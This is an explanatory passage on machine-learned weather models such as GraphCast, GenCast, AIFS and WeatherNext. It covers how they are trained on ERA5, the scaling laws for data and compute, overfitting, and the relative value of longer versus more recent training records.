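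The best possible line is *y* = *x* − 1/6. It is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, and its average squared error of 1/180, or about 0.0056, is the line's structural error. Estimating the line from *n* noisy measurements adds about 0.21/*n*. This is slightly more than the rule's 0.2/*n*, because the misfit acts as a little extra noise. The polynomial has no structural error because it includes an *x*² term, but estimating its ten numbers adds about 10 × 0.1/*n*, or 1.0/*n*.

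| Measurements | Error of the line | Error of the polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0098 | 0.0200 |
| 140 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 |
| 1,000 | 0.0058 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 0.0056 | 0.0001 |

Below roughly 140 measurements, the line is more accurate because the polynomial bends to fit the noise. Above that, the polynomial is more accurate, and the gap grows with more measurements. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 measurements reduces the polynomial's error by 90 percent and the line's by only about 3 percent, because the line already has very nearly the best slope and intercept a line can have.

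A numerical weather model has a much better form than the straight line, since the physics it calculates on the grid is well established and the doubtful formulas are mostly the parameterizations. Its structural error may therefore be small, and a more flexible model might need a great deal of data to beat it. Unlike the polynomial, a learned model can't represent the truth exactly. The example shows only that a model with a fixed form has a minimum error that a longer record can't reduce.

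But a person can reduce the structural error. If the first forecaster plots the line's errors, they form a clear curve, which suggests adding an *x*² term. The new formula has three adjustable numbers and no structural error, so its error is about 0.3/*n*, less than a third of the polynomial's at any sample size. Experts can reduce structural error in numerical models too. The humidity errors over India point to a missing process, irrigation, and adding it to the IFS would change the model's form, which tuning cannot do. Experts can also replace a doubtful formula inside the physical model with a neural network, so that the data determine the form as well as the constants.

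## How does a learned model turn forty years of weather into forecasts?

Training a learned model on past weather determines nearly its whole formula, whereas tuning a numerical model on past weather changes a few constants. GraphCast is a good example to follow step by step because DeepMind published its full design and later models kept much of it. ECMWF ran GraphCast as an experiment beside its own models until it upgraded AIFS in May 2026. Google's current model is WeatherNext 3, which went into Search, Gemini and Maps in September 2026, according to Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026).

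### One step of six hours

GraphCast starts each step from two states because DeepMind's team found that two worked better than one, and that a third didn't help enough to justify the extra memory. Each state has 227 values at each grid point. Five describe the surface: temperature, two components of the wind, pressure and rainfall. The other 222 are six quantities at each of 37 levels: temperature, humidity, three components of the wind, and the height of the level. With about a million grid points, one state contains 236 million numbers. The network also receives inputs that don't need to be forecast, such as the time of day, incoming sunlight, elevation and whether a point is land or sea.

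The calculation has three stages:

1. An encoder condenses the grid onto a mesh of 40,962 points spread evenly around the globe.
2. A processor runs 16 rounds of updates. In each round, every mesh point takes in information from the points it has links to and recalculates its own numbers.
3. A decoder converts the result back to the grid as a change over six hours, which GraphCast adds to the current state.

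Since the network only calculates the change, an output of zero everywhere would give a persistence forecast, and training has to improve on that.

Neighboring mesh points are about 120 kilometers apart, so with links between neighbors alone, 16 rounds of passing information along the links could carry it about 1,900 kilometers. GraphCast also has longer links, up to about 7,000 kilometers. According to *GraphCast*, removing the longer links made almost every forecast worse, and the model no longer beat HRES on the height of pressure levels at lead times under five days. The fastest pressure waves travel at roughly 300 meters a second, or 6,500 kilometers in six hours, much farther than links between neighbors could carry information. This probably explains why forecasts of pressure patterns suffered most.

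### What the training reduces

Training adjusts the network's numbers, or weights, by gradient descent. Suppose a model has a single weight, *θ*, and forecasts that tomorrow's departure from normal temperature will be *θ* times today's. Today is 4 degrees warmer than normal and *θ* is 0.9, so the forecast is 3.6 degrees. The next day turns out 2 degrees warmer than normal, so the squared error is 1.6², or 2.56. The gradient is the rate at which the squared error changes as *θ* rises, here 2 × 1.6 × 4 = 12.8. Because the gradient is positive, a slightly lower *θ* reduces the error. Lowering *θ* by 0.01 × 12.8 gives a *θ* of 0.772, a forecast of 3.09 degrees and a squared error of 1.18.

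GraphCast's training does this for 36.7 million weights at once. The quantity it reduces, called the loss, is in simple form

loss = average of *s* × *w* × *a* × (forecast − ERA5)²

where the average runs over starting dates, forecast steps, grid points and variables. The three multipliers decide how much each error counts.

- *s* puts the variables on a common scale. It is one over the variance of a variable's six-hour changes. If a temperature typically changes by 2 degrees in six hours, an error of 2 degrees costs 2² / 2² = 1, and an error of one typical change in pressure or wind also costs 1.
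- *w* sets the importance of each variable and level. In the upper air it is proportional to pressure, so the 500 hPa level counts ten times as much as the 50 hPa level, where the air is much thinner. At the surface, the team adjusted the values during development and settled on 1 for temperature and 0.1 each for pressure, rainfall and the two wind components.
- *a* is the area of the grid cell. Cells on a latitude-longitude grid shrink toward the poles, so a cell at 60 degrees north counts half as much as one on the equator.

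These choices affect what the model does well. The levels from 50 hPa (about 20 kilometers above the ground) upward carry only 0.66 percent of the total weight, and HRES tended to beat GraphCast there. The team suspected the low weight was part of the reason but did not confirm it.

The loss has no term for the laws of physics. A forecast that creates air out of nothing has a higher loss only if it is further from ERA5.

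The main phase of training had 300,000 updates, each using 32 starting dates, for a total of 9.6 million examples. The 39 years from 1979 to 2017 contain about 57,000 six-hourly states, so this phase went through the whole record about 170 times. This phase and a shorter second one took about four weeks in total on 32 of Google's specialized chips.

### Training on longer chains

The main phase trained the network on single six-hour steps, always starting from ERA5 states. In a ten-day forecast, all but the first of the 40 steps start from the network's own output, which contains errors that ERA5 doesn't have. If each step enlarges the error by 10 percent, the error is 45 times as large after 40 steps, compared with 7 times if each step enlarges it by 5 percent. A difference in error growth that hardly matters at six hours can therefore decide how good the forecast is at ten days, and training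 on single steps does little to reduce that growth.

The second phase dealt with this by training the network on chains of forecasts. For 1,000 updates, the network made two six-hour steps in a row, using its first output as input for the second. It then made three steps for the next 1,000 updates, and so on up to 12 steps, or three days. The training compared every step with ERA5 and traced each error back through the steps before it, so an error on day three could change how the network calculated the first six hours.

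Versions trained on shorter chains were better at short lead times and worse at long ones. Some of the long-range gain came from smoother forecasts, because smoothing reduces squared error when the outcome is uncertain. But when the team applied the best possible smoothing to every version, the ones trained on longer chains still had smaller errors at long lead times. Training on chains much longer than 12 steps was hard because each chip had only 32 gigabytes of memory, and the team already needed several techniques to fit a single 12-step example.

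### From one forecast to a range of forecasts

Training a network on squared error pushes it toward the average of the possible outcomes, even when that average won't occur. Suppose a storm may pass either side of a town, so that the strongest gust will be either 10 or 30 meters a second, with equal chances. A forecast of 20 is always wrong by 10, for a squared error of 100. A forecast that picks 10 or 30 at random is exactly right half the time and wrong by 20 the other half, for an average squared error of 200. Training on squared error also produces a single forecast, while forecasters want a range.

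In *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023), the network instead learns to turn random noise into one possible state of the weather 12 hours later. It is a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, and it refines the noise in several passes, guided by the two latest weather states. Different noise gives a different possible state, so repeated runs make an ensemble.

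Price and colleagues trained GenCast only on single steps, yet its 15-day forecasts, which take 30 steps, stay sharp to the end. Training on chains of steps is probably less important here because each output looks like a real state of the atmosphere, so the next step starts from something similar to the training data. The drawback is speed, since every step needs several passes through the network. A 15-day forecast takes about 8 minutes on one chip.

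Newer models get a range of forecasts from a single pass per step. They take random numbers as an extra input, and their training uses a score called the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). In training, the network can make two forecasts, *x*₁ and *x*₂, from the same starting state with different random numbers. If *y* is what happened, the score, which should be as low as possible, is

½(|*x*₁ − *y*| + |*x*₂ − *y*|) − ½|*x*₁ − *x*₂|

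The first part is the average error of the two forecasts, and the second part lowers the score when the two forecasts differ. For the storm, a network that always forecasts 20 scores 10. A network that picks 10 or 30 at random produces two different forecasts half the time, scoring ½(0 + 20) − ½ × 20 = 0. Both forecasts are right a quarter of the time, scoring 0, and both are wrong a quarter of the time, scoring 20. The average is 5, so forecasting the true range now gives a better score than always forecasting the middle value.

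The formula also gives a score of 0 whenever one forecast is exactly right, however wrong the other is. With a true gust of 10, for example, forecasts of 10 and 1,000 score 0. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) introduced a slightly altered score, the "almost fair" CRPS, to avoid a fault of this kind. ECMWF built its learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, on that work and began running it daily with 51 members on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). A second version followed in May 2026. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, this approach was also more accurate than diffusion in tests. ECMWF kept a single-forecast model as well, AIFS Single, which is trained on squared error (*An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025).

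Google uses the same score in the method behind WeatherNext 2, described in Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*. Training scores every place and variable separately, so a network could score well while forecasting a gale in one town and calm air in the next, as long as each town's odds were right. The method avoids this by giving the network only 32 random numbers per step and using the same 32 for the whole globe. Because those few numbers produce all the differences between two forecasts of 87 million values each, neighboring places tend to change together. Training on chains of up to eight steps improved the forecasts, but the method also worked without it.

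| Model | Weights | What training reduces | Step | Longest chain in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 36.7 million | Squared error | 6 hours | 12 steps |
| GenCast | About 57 million | Error in removing noise | 12 hours | 1 step |
| WeatherNext 2 | Four networks of about 180 million | CRPS | 6 hours | 8 steps |

*WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger network that still advances six hours at a time from the two preceding periods and trains on CRPS. The network adds hourly detail within each step and makes 64 forecasts for 15 days.

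### Why the record isn't too short

Forty years once seemed far too short for forecasting from data alone, because the older method, analogue forecasting, depends on finding a past day like today. In 1969, Lorenz searched five years of twice-daily weather data for pairs of similar states and found many mediocre matches but no really good ones. In 1994, Huug van den Dool estimated that a close match would take 10^30 years to find, a figure that *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren’t the Key to Predicting the Current Case* cites to explain why analogues work poorly for El Niño.

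The figure assumes that two weather patterns must match to within the measurement errors of the time, over an area as large as the Northern Hemisphere. Suppose a weather map has a number of independent features, and a random past day has a one in ten chance of matching today in each. Matching one feature then takes about 10 days of records, matching three takes 1,000 days (less than three years), and matching 33 takes 10^33 days (almost 3 × 10^30 years). Each extra feature multiplies the record needed by ten, so the size of the area matters far more than the length of the record. Van den Dool pointed out that 10 to 100 years could be enough for small areas, or for two or three features.

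Over six hours, the weather in a place depends mostly on conditions within about a thousand kilometers, apart from fast pressure waves. A learned model therefore needs enough past examples of local patterns, such as a cold front approaching a coast, to learn how they change in six hours, but not a past day when the whole hemisphere looked like today. To make a forecast, it combines thousands of these local changes, then repeats the process for the next step. Numerical models similarly calculate each cell from its surroundings over a short time, and they can forecast a global pattern that has never occurred before.

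The network also applies the same weights at every point on the globe, so fronts over Japan and France both help to train the same formula. The network can use the elevation, latitude and season in its inputs to adjust for local differences. Analogue forecasting has to treat the two fronts as separate events unless someone decides in advance that they are comparable.

A network also doesn't need an exact match, even for one region. Like the polynomial fitted to noisy measurements of *x*², it fits a curve to all its examples and can interpolate between them. An analogue forecast relies on one past day, and in a chaotic atmosphere the differences between that day and today grow.

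GraphCast is probably too small to work as a compressed archive that looks up similar days. Its 39 years of training data contain about 13 trillion numbers, or some 370,000 for each of its millions of weights, so it can't store them in any detail. It also performed well on weather from outside its training data. Lam and colleagues tested the version trained on data up to 2017 on the weather of 2018, and it had smaller errors than HRES on 90 percent of 1,380 combinations of variable, level and lead time.

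### How many examples forty years contain

The record has 57,000 maps, each with about a million grid points. Counting each map as one training example gives too low a number for a network that shares its weights across the globe, but counting every grid point in every map gives about 59 billion, which is far too high.

Grid points about 28 kilometers apart usually have nearly the same weather, and the weather at one place usually changes little between noon and six in the evening. For a rough count of independent examples, suppose that a weather system covers a square 1,000 kilometers on a side and that a region gets new weather every five days. About 510 such squares fit on the Earth's surface, and 39 years contain about 2,850 five-day periods, which gives about 1.5 million examples. That is about 1/40,000 of 59 billion, but 25 times the number of maps. Other reasonable assumptions could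 make the count several times larger or smaller.

Even 1.5 million examples is too high a count for some purposes. Tropical weather follows different patterns from weather in the middle latitudes, so examples from one are of limited use for the other. The record also contains far fewer examples of slow changes. El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that shifts weather around the world, comes every two to seven years, so the record has only about ten.

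GraphCast thus has more weights than the record has independent local examples, although each example includes many values. Its training limits how freely the weights can be set by shrinking them slightly at each update, so a weight stays large only if fitting the data keeps increasing its size. The rule for simple equations assumes that the fit can set every constant freely. Under that rule, the extra error grows with the number of adjustable constants divided by the number of cases, so GraphCast would be expected to forecast badly.

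Such limits don't completely prevent overfitting, in which a network fits accidents of its training years that don't recur. Alet and colleagues saw signs of it as they made their networks larger, and to reduce it they halved the weight given to the heights of pressure levels in the loss. Rasp and colleagues report that their model is more accurate on its training years than on new ones. This makes its ensemble too confident, because the model learns how widely to spread its forecasts from its training errors, which are smaller than its errors on new weather. They correct for this with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. During training, forecasts that are scored together have the same parts switched off, so the network can't use dropout to make them differ. In real forecasts, each ensemble member has different parts switched off, which widens the range.

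## Do forecasts keep improving as the training record grows?

GraphCast has more weights than the record has independent examples of local weather, so a longer record ought to help it. Lam and colleagues wrote in 2022 that learned models improve with bigger data. But "more data" can mean either more examples processed during training, including repeats, or more years of weather. Researchers have carefully measured the effect of more examples and found large gains. The few tests of more years suggest that the early part of the record adds little to ordinary forecasts a few days ahead, but that forecasts of some rare events could benefit from thousands of years of data.

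### A power law for training

A scaling law is an empirical power law that relates a network's error to its size, its training data or the computing spent on it. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, looked for such laws in five learned models: AIFS, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Microsoft's Aurora and Nvidia's SFNO. They trained versions of each in several sizes on ERA5 for 1979 to 2020, then scored six-hour forecasts for 2021. Every model had the same grid and, as far as possible, the same variables. The score was one loss for all of them, a weighted average of squared errors much like GraphCast's. If *D* is the amount of data a network has processed, the loss followed

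loss = *a* × *D*^(−*b*)

where *a* and *b* are constants that differ between models. The larger *b* is, the faster the loss falls. The table gives *b* for each model and what the formula implies for longer training.

| Model | *b* | Cut in loss from twice as much training | Cut in loss from ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 0.51 | 30 percent | 69 percent |
| AIFS | 0.46 | 27 percent | 65 percent |
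| Pangu-Weather | 0.43 | 26 percent | 63 percent |
| GraphCast | 0.36 | 22 percent | 56 percent |
| SFNO | 0.34 | 21 percent | 54 percent |

Aurora's loss falls by a factor of 3.2 with ten times as much training. Since the loss is a squared error, the RMSE falls by a factor of about 1.8. GraphCast had the lowest loss after 30 terabytes of data, but Aurora's was lower after 100 terabytes.

Larger networks also did better, as long as they had enough data. Extra weights helped Pangu-Weather much more after training on 30 terabytes of data than after training on 15.

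### Examples are not years

In this formula, *D* counts every example the network processed, including repeats. A network that goes through ten years of weather four times has the same *D* as one that goes through 40 years once, so the law predicts the same loss for both. Yu and colleagues never varied the length of the archive, so their law can't show how much a longer one would help.

They also stopped training early, after processing 100 terabytes. By their figures, 3,000 training steps of 16 examples each use about 40 terabytes, so 100 terabytes is about 120,000 examples. That is roughly two passes through the 61,000 six-hourly states in their 42 years of data, compared with about 170 passes in GraphCast's original training.

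Suppose the law did hold for years of weather, with Aurora's *b*, the highest of the five. A 41st year would multiply the loss by

(41/40)^(−0.51) ≈ 0.987

which is a cut of about 1.3 percent in the loss and 0.6 percent in the RMSE. Halving the loss would take 3.9 times as many years, so a record that began in 1979 would have to run until about 2135. Even this probably overstates the gain. More training also means more updates to the weights, and some of the improvement that Yu and colleagues measured must come from those updates, whether or not the weather is new.

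### Dividing a fixed computing budget

The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the size of the network times the number of examples. With a fixed amount of computing, a developer can train a large network on few examples or a small network on many. The large network uses up the computing before it has learned much, and the small one is too simple to benefit from all its examples, so the loss is lowest at a size in between. If the developer trains networks of several sizes with the same amount of computing and plots the loss against size, the points form a U, with the best size at the bottom.

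Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, drew these curves for ten computing budgets, from 6 × 10^16 to 6 × 10^19 arithmetic operations. They used 15 networks with between 0.7 million and 457 million weights, all with the same simple design and few weather-specific features. The networks were trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2016, and the curves plot their loss on data from 2017.

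Drawing the curves in the usual way would have taken a lot of computing. Developers normally shrink the weight updates gradually over a run of fixed length, so each training budget needs its own run from the beginning. Subramanian and colleagues kept the updates at full size until the last 5 percent of training, then shrank them to zero. For a larger budget, they resumed from the point before the shrinking began. This method gave lower losses than the usual one at every budget they compared, and all the curves together took about 4,000 GPU-hours.

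Across the thousandfold range of budgets, with each tenfold increase in computing, the best network was 3.8 times larger, processed 2.7 times as many examples and had 39 percent less loss. Forecasts up to ten days ahead improved too, although the gains shrank at the largest budgets. Ten times the computing reduced loss most for pressure and the height of pressure levels, by about 60 percent. The reduction for humidity was less than 40 percent, perhaps because humidity varies over shorter distances.

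A network of 204 million weights, close to the best size for the largest computing budget, matched GraphCast on most variables with about a twelfth of the computing. All these networks learned from the same 38 years of data, so forecasts could improve a lot without a longer record.

### Where the trend ends

Subramanian and colleagues then used the trend to plan two much larger training runs. One network had 385 million weights and trained for 3 × 10^20 operations, going through the record about 6 times. The other had 1.24 billion weights and trained for 2.25 × 10^21 operations, going through the record about 14 times. Neither matched the loss that the trend predicted.

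A network of 115 million weights, near the best size for 3 × 10^19 operations, had a loss of 0.0068. The largest run used 75 times as much computing, and a rough extrapolation of the trend gives it a loss of about 0.0027. Its actual loss on 2017 data leveled off at around 0.005.

However, the network came close to the predicted loss on its training years, which is a sign of overfitting. Subramanian and colleagues think the limited data is the most likely cause. They also trained the largest network with more dropout and stronger weight decay. This narrowed the gap in loss between the training years and new years, but the loss on 2017 was worse, at about 0.006, and they stopped that run early.

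They don't rule out that better settings would have helped. The largest run took more than three days on 64 GPUs, which made it impractical to try several versions as they had with smaller networks.

If the cause is limited data, the two losses also show roughly how much additional weather data could help. With an unlimited record, a network would do equally well on training years and new ones, because memorizing would no longer help it. The largest network's loss would then probably settle between its current 0.0027 on training years and 0.005 on new ones. More data might therefore cut its loss on new years by nearly half, or by much less if most of the remaining error comes from chaos and faults in ERA5.

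How much a network memorizes depends on its size as well as on how often it sees the same data. GraphCast processed 9.6 million examples, about twice as many as the 1.24-billion-weight network, and still forecast years outside its training data well. But it has only a thirty-fourth as many weights, so it can memorize much less.

Using more hours of each day doesn't solve the problem. Subramanian and colleagues trained on 333,000 hourly states instead of about 56,000 at six-hour intervals, but the weather at one o'clock is nearly the same as at noon. *ClimateLearn* (2023) offers some evidence that the span of years matters more than the number of states. It compared networks trained on hourly ERA5 data for 1979 to 2010 with others trained on six-hourly output from simulations of 1850 to 2010. The two sets were about the same size, but the networks trained on the longer simulated span forecast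 ERA5 weather as well or slightly better.

### Width, depth and short runs

The two scaling studies reach different conclusions about the best shape for a network. Width is how many numbers a network keeps for each place, and depth is how many rounds of calculation it applies to them. Yu and colleagues compared wide and deep networks with about the same number of weights, and the wide one did better in all five models. A version of GraphCast with 256 numbers per mesh point and one round did better than a version with 128 numbers and 12 rounds. Yu and colleagues infer that the weather changes almost linearly over six hours, so many rounds add little.

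Subramanian and colleagues found that shape hardly mattered except at the extremes, with a slight advantage for depth. These are their results for four networks of about 150 million weights, all of which had the same amount of training:

| Width | Depth | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 48 | 0.0077 |
| 768 | 22 | 0.0074 |
| 1,024 | 12 | 0.0075 |
| 1,536 | 5 | 0.0086 |

The two studies also disagree on how to use extra computing. Yu and colleagues recommend using most of it to train longer, while Subramanian and colleagues found that the best network size grows faster than the number of training examples as computing increases.

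The two studies probably differ because of the length of their training runs. Yu and colleagues used up to about 10^18 operations, a sixtieth of the largest computing budget in Subramanian and colleagues' curves. Some of Yu and colleagues' networks were still improving quickly when training stopped, so longer training was bound to look like the best use of computing. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrow networks may lose information mainly at small sizes, and that depth becomes more useful once a network is wide enough, but they did not test this. Their study is the better guide to the value of a longer record, because Yu and colleagues' runs ended before much overfitting was likely to appear.

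Both studies fitted their scaling laws to the loss on a single six-hour step. A follow-up, *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* (2026), applies Subramanian and colleagues' setup to the errors that build up over many steps.

### Leaving out the first fourteen years

The most direct way to measure how much more years of data help is to train the same model on records of different lengths. ECMWF did this for a version of AIFS that forecasts the sea surface, waves and sea ice along with the atmosphere, described in *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's Data-Driven Forecasting System AIFS* (Hahner, Zampieri and colleagues, 2026). The team's ocean reanalysis starts only in 1993, so they wanted to know what they would lose by leaving out 1979 to 1992.

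They trained one version on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2022 and another on data from 1993 to 2022. As with GraphCast, the main phase, pre-training, used single six-hour steps, and a second phase used chains of up to 12 steps. The second phase also fine-tuned the models, meaning it trained them briefly on a smaller, chosen set of data, here the years 2016 to 2022.

Hahner and colleagues compared the two versions on forecasts of the 500 hPa height from mid-June to mid-December 2023. They found no difference in skill in the northern extratropics and a small difference in the southern extratropics.

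If the power law applied to years of data, then with the exponent *b* that Yu and colleagues found for AIFS, training on 44 years instead of 30 would have cut the loss by 16 percent and the RMSE by about 8 percent. ECMWF would have noticed such a gain, since the unusually good 2024 upgrade of the IFS improved many scores by less.

But the test covers only six months and one variable, which is among the easiest to forecast. Both versions also had the same fine-tuning on seven recent years, which Hahner and colleagues say strongly influences how the final model behaves. Fine-tuning may therefore have erased a difference that existed after pre-training. This matters little to a center that always fine-tunes, because its forecasts come from fine-tuned models, which showed no difference.

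The missing years were also probably the least valuable in the record, because observations were sparser and centers had not yet learned to use satellite data properly. Leaving out 14 recent years might have done more harm.

NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines physical equations with neural networks, also produced steady forecasts after training on a short record. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) describes a coarse version trained only on data from 1979 to 2000 and tested on the following 21 years. Its skill at forecasting the height of pressure levels stayed nearly constant throughout the test period, though a longer training record might still have improved its forecasts.

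Even a much shorter record can produce a useful model. *Bridging short- and medium-range weather forecasting with machine learning* (2026) describes a model trained on only eight years of data, without pre-training on ERA5. Early prototypes had a lower RMSE than GFS and HRRR, the global and regional numerical models of the US National Weather Service. The developers plan to add pre-training because they expect it to improve forecasts further, especially outside the region that HRRR covers.

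These results are compatible with the overfitting that Subramanian and colleagues found. The atmospheric version of AIFS has 253 million weights, fewer than either of the two networks that missed the trend. A network of that size may gain little from more than 30 years of data, while one with a billion weights could benefit from more than 40. If so, a longer record becomes more valuable as developers build larger networks, but each new year lengthens the record by only about 2 percent.

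### The years before 1979

Developers could quickly lengthen the training record by adding the 39 years from 1940 to 1978, which ERA5 now covers and which would nearly double the usual training set. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues explained in 2023 that developers had left these years out because the extension was fairly new and because the scarcity of satellite data before 1980 made it less accurate. Most learned models still start their training in 1979, according to *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026). There is at least one exception, FuXi-S2S, a Chinese model that forecasts several weeks ahead.

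None of these studies compares a model trained from 1940 with the same model trained from 1979, so the value of the extra years is unknown. In the ECMWF test, the years 1979 to 1992 added almost nothing, so earlier and less well-observed years would probably add little to the same kind of model.

A reanalysis also relies on the numerical model wherever observations are sparse, so a network trained on 1950 data for the southern oceans would largely learn how the IFS behaves, including its errors. This is less of a problem over Europe and North America, which had many weather stations and balloons by then, and a developer could weight each region and period in training by the quality of its data.

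Older years are also useful for testing. Most learned models have not trained on the years since 2018, but the monsoon reaches India once a year, so those years provide only a handful of cases. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* tests models on 1965–1978 as well as 2019–2024, which raises the number of test years from 6 to 20. Poor starting data probably make forecasts for the older years less accurate than a model's forecasts would be today.

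### Thousands of years of heatwaves

Forecasting rare events takes much more data. Miloshevich, Cozian and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks*, trained a small network to predict the probability that an extreme 14-day heatwave would begin in France a given number of days later. Real records are too short to test how much data this takes, so they used the climate model PlaSim to simulate 8,000 years under a constant 1990s climate.

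The network's inputs were maps of 500 hPa height over the Northern Hemisphere and of temperature and soil moisture in France. The height map's influence on the forecast fades within a week or so. Dry ground makes heatwaves more likely because less of the sun's energy goes into evaporating water, and soil moisture changes slowly, so it remains useful for a month or more.

Miloshevich and colleagues scored the forecasts from 0, for the historical odds, to 1, for a perfect forecast. They trained the same network on three lengths of record and tested each on simulated years it had not seen:

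- With 7,200 years, the score was about 0.45 for a heatwave starting immediately and declined with lead time.
- With 800 years, the score was up to about 10 percent lower.
- With 100 years, the score was nearly half what it was with 7,200. The network didn't even learn the steady influence of soil moisture properly.

The score was still rising at 7,200 years of training data. Miloshevich and colleagues estimate that it would stop rising between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of years.

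The length of the record also determined which inputs were worth using. With 100 years of data, the network did better with a height map of only the North Atlantic and Europe than with one of the whole hemisphere. With 800 years or more, the hemispheric map was better, and with 7,200 years it raised the score by up to 10 percent. Distant weather evidently contains useful information about French heatwaves, but a network needs centuries of examples to separate it from coincidence. Miloshevich and colleagues also tried adding maps from previous days and other altitudes. Neither helped significantly even with 7,200 years, though they suspect the record was still too short for the network to benefit from the other altitudes.

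The gap between 100 years and several thousand is too large to be due only to the kind of network used or to differences between PlaSim's weather and real weather, though another kind of network might need fewer years.

The heatwave network needs much more data than a weather model because its task provides far fewer independent examples. GraphCast learns six-hour changes in the weather, and the record holds perhaps 1.5 million independent examples. The heatwave network has to predict heatwaves in one country over the next few weeks directly from today's weather map. Each summer contains only about six separate 14-day periods, and few of them include an extreme heatwave. A once-in-ten-years heatwave in France appears about ten times in a century of data, and four or five times in the ERA5 data since 1979.

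A learned weather model can forecast a heatwave by stepping forward six hours at a time, so it can draw on all its examples of ordinary weather. This works only while detailed forecasts have skill, which is two or three weeks at best. The odds of a hot month or season depend on slow influences such as soil moisture and El Niño, and the record is probably far too short for a network to learn much about those odds directly. One more year of data will hardly change that.

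## What does newer data add that more data does not?

The newest year of data hardly lengthens the training record, but it may improve the model more than an older year would, because its weather is usually the most similar to the weather the model will forecast next.

### GraphCast with four end dates

DeepMind's team trained four versions of GraphCast on data from 1979 through 2017, 2018, 2019 or 2020, then used each to forecast the weather of 2021. According to *GraphCast*, versions with later end dates generally had smaller errors, though the one trained through 2017 was still competitive with HRES on 500 hPa height.

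The longest run used three more years of data than the shortest. Those years had better observations than most of the record, and they were closer to 2021 in climate and in slow cycles such as El Niño. The team speculated that the network exploits recent statistical biases in the weather, but wrote that the reason for the improvement is "not fully understood".

The amount of data probably explains little of the improvement. If the power law that Yu and colleagues fitted to GraphCast held for years of weather, three extra years would cut the RMSE by about 1.3 percent. Hahner and colleagues found that leaving out 14 early years made a negligible difference for AIFS. Comparing training on 1979–2017 with training on 1982–2020 would be a cleaner test because the periods are equally long, but DeepMind did not run it.

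Recent data can be more useful than older data for training a weather model, even though the laws of physics have not changed, because the model may not receive everything that affects the weather. GraphCast's inputs leave out ocean temperature, sea ice, land use, the composition of the air and the year. Christopher Subich of Canada's weather service suggests that a network trained on a short recent period may infer the effects of these missing inputs better.

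Suppose that over six hours the air above a stretch of Arctic sea warms by 1 degree if the water is frozen and by 4 degrees if it is open. In a 40-year record, the sea was frozen every October for the first 30 years and open for the last 10. A network that cannot tell the two apart will learn the average, 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.75 degrees, although the right answer is now 4. Adding three more years of open water raises the average only to 1.9, but training the network a little further on just the last ten years moves its prediction toward 4. A real network can partly infer the ice from the air temperature, so its error would be smaller, but the same effect is why developers fine-tune on recent years as well as adding them to the record.

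### Two and a half years of Canadian weather

In *Efficient Fine-Tuning of 37-Level GraphCast with the Canadian Global Deterministic Analysis*, Subich (2025) adapted GraphCast to the analyses of Canada's numerical system. Upgrades to that system in July 2019 and December 2021 left only about two and a half years of consistent data between them. The fine-tuning took 37.4 GPU-days, compared with about 900 chip-days for GraphCast's original training.

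He first reset GraphCast's input scales, mainly because the Canadian analyses have very different humidity in the stratosphere. Then he trained the network on single six-hour steps, and finally on chains of 2, 4, 8 and 12 steps. To separate the effect of recent data from that of switching to Canadian data, he repeated the procedure with ERA5 data for the same years.

The table gives the RMSE of the 500 hPa height in 2023, in meters. Each forecast started from the analyses named in its column and was scored against them.

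| Lead time | Canadian numerical model | GraphCast, Canadian analyses, before tuning | After tuning | GraphCast, ERA5, before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5.9 | 8.5 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| 5 days | 37.1 | 38.7 | 31.6 | 31.2 | 31.3 |
| 10 days | 87.6 | 81.1 | 79.4 | 76.0 | 82.6 |

Fine-tuning on Canadian data cut the five-day error by 18 percent, which took the model from slightly worse than the Canadian numerical model to 15 percent better. Fine-tuning on ERA5 data cut the one-day error by 9 percent, made no difference at five days and raised the ten-day error by 9 percent. Most of the Canadian gain therefore came from adapting to a different kind of analysis, and newer data alone helped only for the first few days of the forecast.

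The ERA5 run may understate the value of newer data, because GraphCast also overfitted. Its scores improved for the 2019–2021 training period, but only part of the gain lasted into 2022 and 2023. A version whose training stopped at two-day forecast chains overfitted less and had a five-day error 2.5 percent below the original model's, though it was still worse at ten days. Subich also tested the tuned models on weather from just before the training period and found no improvement. He takes this as weak evidence that recent analyses contain information from newer observations that a network can learn to use. A change in the climate could also explain the result.

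### The same practice at ECMWF

ECMWF fine-tunes AIFS on the analyses that its forecasts start from. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) explains how these analyses now differ from ERA5. The current system that produces them uses a newer IFS and a finer grid, and it updates the ocean and sea ice along with the atmosphere, while ERA5 takes its sea-surface temperatures and sea ice from outside sources.

AIFS Single version 1.1, released in 2025, was trained on ERA5 data up to 2022 instead of 2020 and fine-tuned on seven years of ECMWF's own analyses (2016–2022) instead of two. According to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, it was about 4 to 6 percent better than its predecessor overall, and most of the gain outside rainfall came from the larger and more recent data. ECMWF also changed the training schedule and the list of variables, so the whole improvement can't be attributed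 to the data.

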